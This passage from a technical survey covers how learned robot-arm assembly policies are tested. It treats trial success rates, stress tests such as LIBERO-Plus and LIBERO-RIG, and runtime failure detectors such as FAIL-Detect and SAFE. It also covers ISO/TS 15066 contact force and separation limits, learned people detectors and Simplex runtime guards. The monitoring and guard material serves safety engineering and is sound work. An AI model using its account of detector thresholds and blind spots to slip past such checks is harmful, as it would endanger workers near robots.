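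The student succeeded in 133 of 140 trials, or 95%. Each condition had only ten trials, but the student clearly outperformed HIL-SERL with cameras on eight insertions that were absent from training. It succeeded in 73 of 80 trials, while HIL-SERL failed all 80. The student did worst on a D-SUB plug, a wide connector with many pins, which it inserted in five of ten trials. After another half hour of training with a new teacher that specialised in that plug, it succeeded in all ten. When Kowalski and colleagues trained it further without a teacher, it never succeeded.

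A student without cameras is unaffected by clutter and shadows, which is why it transfers so well, but it cannot distinguish a finger from the rim of a socket. When it slips off a surface, it tries again, and Kowalski and colleagues regard this persistence as a strength. A cell that people can enter would need some other device to detect them.

Human-guided practice is now spreading to larger models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) reviews several projects that use it to improve vision-language-action models. It criticises such methods for learning the whole task at once and for neglecting changes in what the cameras see. The first criticism doesn't apply to SHaRe-RL, and the second doesn't apply to VE2VF.

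Practice can also bring people close to the robot when its behaviour is least predictable. In some of Luo and colleagues' tasks, the policy explored with partly random movements, and the operator put the parts back by hand after an attempt. Their controller limited contact force much as FORGE's did, by keeping its target close to the arm. Stranghöner and colleagues scripted the reset, so nobody had to handle the connector between attempts.

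### What goes on the score sheet

In all of these trials, the main result is whether the robot finished the job. Some teams also report how long it took and how often a person had to take over. Takeovers can distort the success rate, because an attempt that a person rescued during training may still count as a success. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which compares a newer method with HIL-SERL on five tasks, therefore separately tests the final policies without human help.

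The takeovers could be a useful record of near misses, since an operator often steps in just before something goes wrong. But the published figure is the share of time steps under human control, so readers can't tell whether an operator took over to stop the arm from hitting the table or because they were tired of waiting.

The teams mention damage only in passing. Kernbach and colleagues report that no connectors broke, and credit the force controller. Luo and colleagues report that the computer started up after their robot had assembled parts of it. Neither team says how close the parts came to breaking. Stranghöner and colleagues tested collisions against a rigid stop, which shows how hard the arm pushes but not how a hand or chest would respond. None of the teams measured force on anything that resembled a person.

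Barreiros and colleagues come closest to recording harmful events. For each trial, the operator answered yes-or-no questions, some about progress and some about mistakes, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. A factory could add its own questions, such as whether a part fell, the force exceeded a limit, or the arm left its assigned space. It could ask these about successful attempts as well as failed ones, with very little extra work.

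Even then, the number of trials would limit what the results could show. The bound for perfect scores applies to any event, so a robot that drops no parts in 100 trials could still have a drop rate of up to 3%. To show by trials alone that a dangerous movement happens less than once in a million parts, a factory would need about three million trials without one. At one part a minute, day and night, that would take almost six years, and the policy would have to stay the same throughout.

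## Stress tests: what happens when the surroundings change

Chisari and colleagues kept the lighting and background uniform in their trials of FLUX-mimic, which a factory can't do for long. In People's Daily Online's *Robot 'interns' hit the factory floor in S China's Guangxi*, an instructor at the car maker Dongfeng Liuzhou says that lighting, humidity and the surrounding setup can all affect the humanoid robots that practise moving bins and sorting parts there. The article gives no figures for these effects. Stress tests measure them by changing one condition, such as the position of a camera, and comparing the success rate before and after.

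### One change at a time

Many stress tests of vision-language-action models start from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Good models complete more than 90% of them. However, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects start in very slightly different places.

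*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven conditions: the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of the objects. The test set has 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026), and a policy attempts each variant once. The table shows results for five of the seven conditions. The results for the first three models come from *LIBERO-Plus*. Those for the fourth, ABot-M0, come from *RoboSeed* (2026), and that model had no extra training on the changed scenes.

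| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Camera | 1.1% | 15.8% | 59.7% | 65.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 61.0% | 81.5% | 83.9% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| Background | 25.3% | 78.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% |

π0 and OpenVLA-OFT have almost the same success rate in the original scenes, but OpenVLA-OFT copes far better with a moved camera. A camera on the wrist helps a great deal. A version of OpenVLA-OFT that used only the fixed camera fell to 16.8% when that camera moved. The wrist camera also explains much of the resistance to lighting changes, because its close-up view stays fairly stable. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera completely, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

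Newer models have improved, but unevenly. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) completed 87.8% of all LIBERO-Plus variants and 96.2% of those with a changed starting pose, but only 60.9% with a changed camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model whose success rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed, but from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. A factory that relies on such a model would need to repeat its trials whenever someone remounts a camera.

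A policy that copes well with changes in wording may be ignoring the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of ten tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. Fei and colleagues then changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce next to it. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the soup. In a car plant, a policy like this might keep mounting the previous control unit after the order had changed to a similar-looking variant.

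### When the robot itself changes

The robot's own hardware also changes over time. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the LIBERO tasks the same and changed 11 properties of the simulated robot, including its camera mounts, calibration, control rate and gripper pads, each at five levels of severity. At the first level, the fixed camera turned by 2 degrees or the pads changed size by 5%, and by the fifth, the camera turned by 25 degrees. Averaged over eight models, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the first level, 76.7% at the third and 50.9% at the fifth.

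One of these faults leaves the camera images unchanged. If the robot's stored value for the angle between camera and arm is wrong, every command sends the gripper in a slightly wrong direction. A 2-degree error makes a 100 mm movement end 3.5 mm to one side. That is often accurate enough for the LIBERO tasks, but it is 140 times the offset permitted for the 20 mm peg. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96.6% to an average of 67.3% across the levels of this fault. Extra training on altered images helped it cope with moved cameras but not with this fault.

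The calibration error barely affected another model, X-VLA, whose success rate fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%. X-VLA outputs the pose the gripper should reach, whereas most of the other models output a shift from the current pose. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the robot keep correcting the remaining error, while errors in successive shifts can add up. But when the fixed camera turned, X-VLA's success rate fell to 32.9%, so a buyer needs to know which faults are likely in a particular cell.

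Published tests also disagree about how much noise in the gripper's reported pose matters. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 changes, and their success rates fell from between 79% and 97% to between 40% and 63%. Hiding part of the view did the most damage, followed by noise in the gripper's reported pose, which left the models with 39% of their normal success on average. Cui and colleagues added errors of up to 50 mm to the reported pose and found no loss. Both teams tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, and both describe the noise as affecting only what the policy receives. Differences in the size or form of the noise may explain the conflict. For now, neither result is good evidence about how a policy would respond to a faulty position sensor.

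### Why a policy carries on regardless

When Zhou and colleagues also removed the salad dressing, the robot reached for the place where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they put a tin of soup there instead, it picked up the soup. When they gave it a meaningless string of letters as its instruction, it moved much as before and went for the dressing.

Training explains a good deal of this, because behavioural cloning measures only how closely the network's output matches the demonstrations. Suppose the bottle stands in nearly the same place in every demonstration. A network that finds the bottle in the image and a network that always reaches for that place have almost the same error, so training does little to favour the first. The difference appears only when somebody moves the bottle. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once the object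 had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 still had some successes up to about 0.4.

The training error also doesn't measure how the network performs in situations missing from the demonstrations. The network still produces an output in these situations, because it turns any set of readings into a movement. It has no output that means "this scene is unfamiliar" unless the developers add one. Flow matching can make the problem harder to see, because its output tends to resemble a demonstrated movement. The arm may therefore move smoothly even when the movement is wrong for the scene, which can make it look competent to someone standing nearby.

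### How far this applies to assembly

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks closer to fitting car parts than household tasks are, such as inserting a peg and plugging in a charger. It covers 28 simulated tasks and 19 kinds of change. Changing the starting positions again lowered success sharply. On the two-armed tasks, randomising them cut success by 51% for π0.5 and by 41% for ACT, a smaller imitation-learning model. But even without any changes, π0.5 completed only 12.6% of its attempts at these tasks.

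Morgan and colleagues repeated five of the one-armed tasks on a real robot, using ACT. The simulated success rates explained about half of the variation in the real ones. Simulation was better at predicting the relative effect of each change, with an average error of 12 percentage points. That supports using simulation to identify which changes matter, but none of the five tasks was an insertion. The simulator also poorly models friction and compliance, which largely determine whether a peg jams.

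A few real assembly trials have produced comparable results. Kowalski and colleagues' policy without cameras handled most new connectors, while a camera-based method failed with all of them. FORGE nearly always failed after being moved to a different arm. There is much less evidence on how other changes, such as a knocked camera, worn gripper fingers or oil on the parts, affect assembly policies.

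Most stress tests also change only one thing at a time, while a factory may have a dim lamp and a shifted camera on the same day. Fei and colleagues devised a measure of whether two changes interact. It equals zero when

$$s_{AB} = \frac{s_A\,s_B}{s_0}$$

where $s_0$ is the success rate with no change, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the rates with one change each, and $s_{AB}$ is the rate with both. If ABot-M0 followed this rule, moving the camera and changing the starting pose together would bring it down to about 41%. A negative value means that the combination is harder than the separate results suggest.

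Stress tests cover only the changes their designers thought of. In 2025, LIBERO-Plus varied seven conditions, but not the control rate or gripper wear. A year later, LIBERO-RIG varied both, but didn't include oily parts or a hand in the workspace. Testing more changes makes surprises less likely, but it doesn't show how many remain. Deliberately manipulating a policy's inputs has also caused failures, and tests with random changes are a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed.

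As in ordinary trials, a robot that freezes when the light changes gets the same score as one that swings its arm into the bench.

### Detecting a failure while it happens

Since testers can't foresee every change, developers have built programs that watch a policy at work and raise an alarm when something seems wrong. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduced FAIL-Detect, which needs only successful runs to learn from. They had noticed that a single policy for putting a square on a peg failed in many ways. It dropped the square early or late, left it tilted on the peg, or never picked it up. Collecting examples of every such failure would be slow, and a detector trained on them could still miss a new kind. Their best version works as follows:

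1. Score: a network learns to convert observations from successful runs into random noise of a standard size. During operation, it converts the latest images and joint positions in the same way. Familiar observations give noise of roughly the usual size, while unfamiliar ones tend to give larger values. The score $s_t$ is the squared size of the result at time $t$.
2. Threshold: the developers record the scores from a separate set of successful runs. They calculate the average score at each moment, $\mu_t$, and add a margin $h_t$.
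3. Alarm: the program raises an alarm as soon as $s_t > \mu_t + h_t$.
4. Response: the robot stops, or a person comes to look.

The threshold changes over time because some parts of a normal job, such as first contact, look more unusual than others. The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting limits from past examples. In a simple version, the developers record the most that each successful run rose above the average, then sort these values. With 39 runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the second-highest value becomes the margin. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, provided it comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. With fewer than 19 runs, no threshold can support that guarantee.

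The guarantee covers only false alarms and doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. A change in lighting can invalidate it by making every run look unusual. Unfamiliar conditions don't always lead to failure. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a person pulled at a towel while a real robot was folding it, and the robot sometimes recovered and finished. Over the whole set of simulated and real tasks, they report that FAIL-Detect was faster and more accurate than earlier detectors.

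A detector with a 5% false alarm rate can still raise more false alarms than true ones. On the production line that handles one part a minute with a 95% success rate, the robot fails 24 times in an eight-hour shift. A detector that catches 80% of failures would catch about 19 of these and also raise about 23 false alarms. If a person has to check each alarm inside the cell, the detector nearly doubles the number of visits. Measuring the detection rate also takes many failures. A detector that caught all 20 failures in a test could still have a true miss rate of almost 14%, by the same calculation as for perfect trial scores.

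Other detectors measure how much the policy's proposed movements vary. π0, for example, can predict 50 steps, carry out five and predict again, so 45 steps appear in both predictions. If the two versions differ widely, the policy's predictions are probably uncertain. Some of these methods generate many alternative movements at every step, which takes time. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) used 32 samples for the methods it was compared with and ran them on recordings because they were too slow for live operation. Detectors that measure disagreement may also miss the mistakes that Zhou and colleagues found, since a policy can consistently reach for the same empty spot.

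VLA-FAIL combines two scores and raises an alarm if either one is too high. This can catch more kinds of failure, but it can also raise more false alarms. If each score raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, the two together can do so in up to 10%.

SAFE, another detector from 2025, computes its score from the internal features of the vision-language-action model. A small network learns from successful and failed runs which patterns in those features come before a failure. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on such a detector and adds deliberately altered scenes to its training and calibration. This is a sensible response to the weakness of the conformal guarantee, but it again depends on someone choosing the right alterations.

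An alarm also has to come early enough, so *FailureSpot* (2026) labels when each failure begins and compares that with the time of the alarm. It also records when a robot returns to normal after a mistake, so a brief slip need not count as a failed run. An arm moving at 250 mm per second covers about 130 mm between two of FLUX-mimic's predictions, so a detector that checked only each new prediction could be too late to stop the arm from hitting someone.

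The right response to an alarm depends on what has gone wrong. The robot might retry a missed grasp, but it should stop pushing on a jammed part. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector could name the type of failure. On a real robot, the detector was right 54% to 57% of the time for tasks it had trained on, compared with 20% for guessing. For new tasks it was right 13% to 22% of the time, no better than guessing. A robot that relied on the diagnosis to choose its response would therefore often choose the wrong one.

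For this reason, *RESCUE* (2026) argues that developers should judge an alarm together with the action it triggers. Its method returns the robot and policy to an earlier state, tries different interventions from there, and compares the resources each one needs to finish the job. A factory could compare stopping with retrying in the same way, but it would also have to account for injury, because the option that uses the fewest resources may be to keep moving while someone is close by.

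None of these scores measures danger. A hand in the camera image may set off the alarm because it looks unfamiliar, but it may not if the demonstrators' hands often appeared in the training images.

### Replanning, and moving a skill to another arm

Some robots can adapt as well as stop. CoRMA adjusts its next push using the recent history of contact forces, but it can't change the order of the steps in a job. The system in *SymSkill* (Shao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) can. From a few demonstrations, it learns short skills, such as picking up a lid, and conditions, such as the lid being on the pan. Each condition is a range of relative poses between two objects. For every skill, the system stores which conditions must hold before the skill starts, which must hold throughout and which should hold at the end.

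A planner uses these lists to chain skills into a sequence that reaches the goal. While the robot works, the program keeps checking the conditions. If the robot drops an object, a condition fails, and in less than a tenth of a second the planner makes a new plan from the current situation. The program also shifts the target of the failed skill a little, because repeating the same movement would probably fail again.

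In 12 simulated kitchen tasks with ten attempts each, the robot succeeded 85% of the time with checks and replanning and 65% without them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit ranged from nothing on tasks the robot did perfectly without them to 60 percentage points for taking an object out of a cabinet. Most of the remaining failures came from picking and placing objects, where the arm sometimes hit a tall container.

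Shao and colleagues interrupted a real robot arm as it moved a banana to a plate. They closed the lid of the pan, moved the plate and put an obstacle in the way, and the robot still finished the task. This demonstrates three kinds of recovery, but without a success rate. The system also relies on separate tracking of every relevant object's pose. It can steer around an obstacle it knows about, but the planner can't account for a hand that the tracking misses.

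Changing the robot is a different problem, because two arms may need different joint movements to follow the same path. EPFL's *How to teach the same skill to different robots* describes kinematic intelligence, a solution that researchers at the Swiss university published in 2026. They used motion capture to record a person performing a task and converted the recording into a general rule for movement. They then adapted the rule to each arm mathematically, using a classification of how arms of different designs can and cannot move.

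The classification matters because every arm has poses in which it loses the ability to move in some direction. The joint speeds $\dot{q}$ that produce a hand velocity $v$ are

$$\dot{q} = J(q)^{-1}\,v$$

where $J$ is a matrix that depends on the joint angles $q$. Near such a pose, for example when the elbow is almost straight, $J$ becomes nearly impossible to invert, and a slow movement of the hand can require very fast joints. The adapted rule steers each arm away from these poses and from the ends of its joints' range. The classification by Gupta, Salunkhe and Billard covers one family of three-jointed mechanisms, which form the building blocks of many commercial arms but not of all.

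In the main demonstration, three different commercial robots pushed a wooden block off a conveyor belt, placed it on a table and threw it into a basket. They still managed this when the researchers changed which robot did which step. EPFL describes the robots as staying within "safe and feasible limits", but "safe" here refers to the arm's mechanical limits, and a robot can stay within them and still hit someone. None of the tasks involved a tight fit, so the result doesn't show that a skill for inserting pegs would transfer as easily.

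### Recognising a dangerous request

All the tests so far assume that the robot should complete its task, but sometimes it should refuse. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, first published in 2025, tests whether the models that control robots recognise dangerous instructions and scenes. A question might be whether a robot should put a plastic crate on a hot plate. Some of the benchmark's questions draw on hospital records of injuries, and a later version added video.

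A good score means that a model can identify a hazard when asked about it. Whether the robot uses that ability when it acts depends on its design. A separate planner can reject a dangerous instruction before the arm moves. A policy that converts images and words directly into movements has no such step, and the policies that acted on meaningless strings of letters would probably act on a dangerous instruction too.

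Assembly instructions are usually harmless, but "Mount the control unit on the bracket" becomes dangerous when a worker is holding the bracket. The robot would have to detect the worker's hand in time, and a model that takes seconds to answer a question about a picture is too slow for that.

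## Measurements on people: how much force and how little distance are acceptable

Two main methods can protect a worker's hand near the bracket without a fence. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but the contact must be gentle enough to tolerate. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops before it can reach anyone. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, describes both. To use them, engineers need to know how much force hurts, how fast people move and how quickly the robot can stop.

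### Where the contact limits come from

Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small metal probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. The force rose steadily until the volunteer felt the pressure turn into pain, and a film on the probe recorded the peak pressure. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports 12,047 such measurements. (DGUV is the German Social Accident Insurance, which paid for the study.)

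The force that caused pain varied widely between volunteers. On the index fingertip of the weaker hand, the most sensitive tenth felt pain by 35 newtons, half felt it by 58, and the least sensitive tenth felt it only at 102 or more.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) contains the limits that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. The table shows some of them, with the stiffness that DGUV uses to imitate each body part in tests.

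| Body part | Force limit when clamped | Pressure limit when clamped | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 40 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 25 N/mm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 10 N/mm |
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |

The pressure limits come from the Mainz study. Each is the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three quarters of them felt pain at or below the limit. A robot that stays within the limits can therefore still hurt most people slightly. Staying within them is better evidence that a person won't be injured, because pain usually starts well before damage. The Mainz measurements caused 16 bruises. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions With Collaborative Robots* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues,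 2022) cites early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the limit for pain.

The force limits come from a review of 180 publications, and DGUV sets them below the level that causes even minor injury. DGUV doubles both limits for a brief blow to a body part that can move away, but allows no increase for the head and face.

*Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) describes most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as provisional. To replace them, Fraunhofer tested 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body. It used a probe for clamping and a pendulum for impacts, which struck a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles beforehand. They tolerated more force in impacts than in clamping, but the difference varied a good deal between body parts, so doubling the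 clamping limit to get the impact limit is only a rough rule.

Both studies accepted only healthy people, and Fraunhofer also required them to be of working age. Fraunhofer's physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions. Behrens and colleagues estimated the neck limits from those for the temple. They also left out women's chest muscles. Women had lower pain thresholds at some points, yet the proposed limits assume a workforce that is 70% male. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact Situations*, another volunteer study, excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure or asthma, which are common among factory workers.

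ISO has since moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for robot applications and cells, published in Britain as BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). The new edition covers workplaces that admit only working adults. Its rules for separation distance are in a normative annex, which is mandatory for anyone claiming to follow the standard, but its contact limits are in an informative annex, which is guidance. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", since only a whole application, with its tool, part and program, can be collaborative. The companion standard for the robot itself now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few, according to *Warning! Explicit Content* by Nelson Shea (2025), who led the introduction of ISO/TS 15066.

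### From a tolerable force to a permitted speed

Robots are easier to limit by speed than by the force of a future collision. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli show how ISO/TS 15066 converts one into the other. The model treats the robot as a mass $m_R$, the body part as a mass $m_H$, and the soft tissue between them as a spring of stiffness $k$. On contact, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. The force $F$ is highest at that moment, and the spring has absorbed the energy of their relative motion:

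$$\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

Here $v$ is the speed at impact and $\mu$ is called the reduced mass. Solving for the speed gives

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's mass as half its moving parts plus its load. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and 2 kg of gripper and control unit therefore counts as 10 kg. For a brief blow to the hand, the force limit is 280 newtons, and the stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre. Suppose the hand is free to move and 0.6 kg of it takes part in the collision. The reduced mass is then 0.57 kg, and

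$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{0.57 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 1.4\ \text{m/s}$$

A hand resting against the bracket can't move away, so the reduced mass rises to the robot's full 10 kg and the permitted speed falls to 0.32 m/s. DGUV also requires the force that remains after the first peak to stay below 140 newtons. The formula doesn't cover this remaining force because it leaves out the motors, which may keep pushing. The robot would have to approach at no more than 0.16 m/s to keep even the first peak below 140 newtons.

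For a given arm and part, the calculated speed limit is the same no matter how often the policy completes the job.

The model is fairly rough because real tissue doesn't behave like a simple spring, and the robot's effective mass depends on its pose and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues report that the half-mass rule is often too cautious, but it can also underestimate the mass and permit too high a speed. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) reports that the specification defines contact inconsistently, so two assessors may classify the same collision differently. The specification also has no separate collision formula for a trapped body part. *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration* (Byner, Clever and colleagues, 2022) proposes one.

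DGUV expects engineers to measure the contact unless they already have reliable data. The engineers fix a device with a suitable spring where a hand might be, let the robot run into it, and record the force and pressure. In most robot cells, the limiting case is a trapped hand or forearm, usually because of the pressure under an edge.

### Why a sharp part defeats the calculation

Pressure is force divided by contact area, so a small area lowers the permitted force. Behrens and Pliske combine the two limits as

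$$F_{\text{allowed}} = \min(pA,\ F_{\max})$$

where $p$ is the pressure limit, $A$ is the contact area and $F_{\max}$ is the force limit. Suppose the robot is holding a metal bracket by one end, and an edge with an area of 0.1 cm² sticks out. The lowest pressure limit for the hand, doubled for a brief blow, is 380 N/cm². The permitted force is then only 38 newtons, and the speed limit for a trapped hand falls from 0.32 to 0.04 m/s.

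Even that figure is unreliable. The volunteer studies used a probe with rounded edges and a face of about 2 cm², and Behrens and colleagues class a contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp. A thin edge can cut the skin, and the pain studies didn't test for cuts. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Nelson Shea asking whether an application is acceptable if a force-limited robot is handling a knife. A factory would do better to cover the edge or keep people away than to calculate a lower speed.

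Rounding or padding an edge spreads the contact over a larger area, and Zanella and colleagues say that doubling this area doubles the permitted speed. But with DGUV's lowest values for the hand, this holds only up to about 0.7 cm², even if the pressure is uniform. Above that area, the force limit determines the permitted speed.

A learned policy makes edges harder to assess because it also determines the grasp. If it picks up the bracket crookedly, a corner that was inside the gripper during the measurements may stick out.

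### Stopping before contact

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be able to stop before a person can reach it. The minimum distance is

$$S = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_r T_r + B + M$$

The first term is the distance the person moves, at speed $v_h$, while the robot reacts (time $T_r$) and brakes (time $T_s$). The robot travels $v_r T_r$ before it starts to brake and $B$ while it brakes. The margin $M$ covers errors in the measured positions and how far a hand can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it.

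Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a common assumption in machine safety, and an arm moving towards them at 1 m/s. If the arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly in 0.3 seconds, it travels 0.15 m while braking. With a total margin of 0.15 m, the distance is

$$S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.04\ \text{m}$$

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s with the same braking strength, it stops sooner and the distance falls to about 0.46 m. At the higher speed, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m.

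### What a learned policy changes

An engineer knows a programmed robot's path and its speed at every point, so they can find the places where the arm might trap a hand and measure the force there. DGUV accepts measurements at a few selected points if the path is well planned.

A learned policy may take a different path each time, and one trained by flow matching can respond differently to the same scene. The engineer therefore has to assume that the arm is moving towards the person at its highest permitted speed, in the pose with the highest effective mass and with the sharpest edge in front.

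Under DGUV's rules, engineers may count a limit on force or speed only if it is a safety function. They must switch off any other limit during the measurement or assume the highest possible value. Limits inside the policy, such as FORGE's penalty for pushing too hard, would therefore not count, even though that penalty made the robot gentler in trials.

Worst-case limits slow the robot. If the arm could trap a hand anywhere, the limit of 0.32 m/s in the example applies to every movement. Carrying a control unit one metre then takes about 3.1 seconds instead of 0.7 seconds at 1.4 m/s. A factory can recover some of this time if a safety function monitors the arm's position and enforces the low speed only near the jig and other places where the arm could trap someone. The higher speed is acceptable only where nothing more delicate than a free hand can get in the way. DGUV wants the layout to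 keep heads out of the robot's path.

A speed limit may also change how well the policy works. If the policy commands movements faster than the limit allows, the arm falls behind, and the policy receives images and force readings that were rare in training. A success rate from trials without the limit is then weak evidence of how well the robot will work in the factory, where the limit applies.

DGUV calls for new measurements after a change of program or parts, and retraining a policy changes the program. Worst-case limits help here, because if the original measurements were based on the worst movement that the safety functions allow, retraining alone shouldn't make the contact worse. The factory would still have to check that the new policy doesn't expose a different edge of the part.

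Fraunhofer's PARU, the system that projects a line of light around the robot, reduces the extra distance needed when the robot's path is unknown. It positions the line using the distance formula from ISO/TS 15066 and adjusts it as the robot moves. A slow arm can therefore have a small protected zone even if its next movement is unknown, as long as the zone allows for the arm speeding up or turning before the next adjustment. According to Fraunhofer, the cameras detect even single fingers, which would reduce the margin needed for a person reaching in. Fraunhofer also claims that no other system allows people so close while meeting the standards, but it gives no distances or detection rate to support this.

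PARU can also project the robot's next movement onto the work area as a warning. With a policy like FLUX-mimic, the warning could cover only about the next half second, because the robot then switches to a new prediction.

### Learned detectors of people

PARU responds to any break in the line and doesn't need to recognise a person. Other developers have trained neural networks to find people in ordinary camera images. *Monitoring RAS operation*, University of York guidance by Peng Wang, Shenglin Wang and colleagues, describes a detector for a cell with one robot and one worker. A network draws one box around the worker and another around the robot in images from an overhead camera. The program reports a potential risk if the boxes overlap slightly and danger if they overlap by more than ten pixels. It can then slow the robot or warn the worker.

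Peng Wang and colleagues repeated the camera calibration five times and found that positions varied by about 5 cm. To allow for this, the program can enlarge the boxes by up to 15 cm. This protects against position errors, but not if the network misses the worker and draws no box.

The network attaches a confidence to every detection, and the program discards those below 80%, so it treats a worker detected with 75% confidence as absent. A lower cut-off would miss fewer people but cause more unnecessary stops, which is usually preferable for a safety sensor. The training images of people also came from a general collection of photographs, few of which were taken from straight above. Peng Wang and colleagues published successful examples but no miss rate.

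They acknowledge that the network may miss someone in a single image, and they rely on the following images to correct this. At 30 images per second, three misses in a row delay the reaction by a tenth of a second, which would add 0.26 m to the distance in the earlier example. A worker who is hidden behind the arm in one image is probably still hidden in the next, and one whose dark clothes blend into the floor will probably be missed again. Three misses in a row are therefore probably more common than the one in a million expected if the network missed people in 1% of images at random. More cameras can reduce the hidden areas, but a network that fails to recognise a crouching person may fail from every angle.

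Testing alone is unlikely to prove that such a detector is good enough. DGUV requires the safety functions of these robots to reach "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If someone approaches the robot ten times an hour and every missed person counts as a dangerous failure, the detector must miss fewer than one approach in ten million. By the same rule as for perfect trial scores, showing this would take about 30 million approaches without a miss. The comparison is rough, because engineers developed performance levels mainly for faults in control systems, but a test with a few thousand images is far too small.

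A safety laser scanner has an easier task because it doesn't have to recognise people. It sweeps a beam across a flat area and calculates distances from the time the reflections take to return. Anything that enters the protected area triggers a stop, whether it is a leg or a trolley. The manufacturer specifies the scanner's response time and the smallest object it reliably detects, and engineers can put both into the distance formula. But a scanner mounted at ankle height doesn't detect an arm reaching over a table, so the margin has to be larger. It can't detect anything behind obstacles either, and harmless objects also stop the robot.

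For now, the scanner is the better choice for stopping the robot. Peng Wang and colleagues state that their approach is not certified for industrial use and should not be the only safety system. A factory could still use a learned detector to slow the arm early when someone approaches, as long as the detector can never cancel a stop from the scanner. If the detector misses someone, the robot keeps moving at normal speed until the scanner stops it, so the protective distance has to be long enough for a stop from that speed.

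## Mathematical guarantees: keeping a learned controller within limits

A safety laser scanner protects people whatever the policy does, but it stops the arm whenever anything enters the area it monitors. Researchers have therefore built guards that calculate, many times a second, how fast the arm can still move without endangering anyone. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible, although proving the policy itself safe would be better.

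Engineers usually place a runtime guard between the policy and the motors instead of proving the policy itself safe. The guard checks every command and changes or blocks any that could lead to harm. Because the guard is much simpler than the policy, engineers can prove that it keeps the robot within stated limits whatever the policy commands. The proof covers rare movements that might take millions of trials to find, and it still holds after the policy is retrained. A statistical failure detector, by comparison, only estimates whether a run looks unusual.

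### Simplex: a trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex arrangement combines a high-performance controller (here, the policy) with a simple controller that engineers trust, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A monitor selects which one controls the machine. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the arrangement to the 1990s. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while the systems were running.

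For an assembly arm, the trusted controller can simply brake. Suppose the arm moves towards a wall at speed $v$ and can brake at $a = 3.3$ m/s². It can stop in time if its distance $d$ from the wall satisfies

$$d \geq \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 1 m/s, the arm needs 0.15 m to stop. The safe region contains every combination of distance and speed that leaves the arm enough room to stop, and the monitor has to switch to the brake before the arm leaves that region. If the monitor checks 100 times a second, the arm moves 1 cm between checks at this speed, so the monitor has to switch with at least 0.16 m left, or slightly earlier if the policy could speed up the arm between checks.

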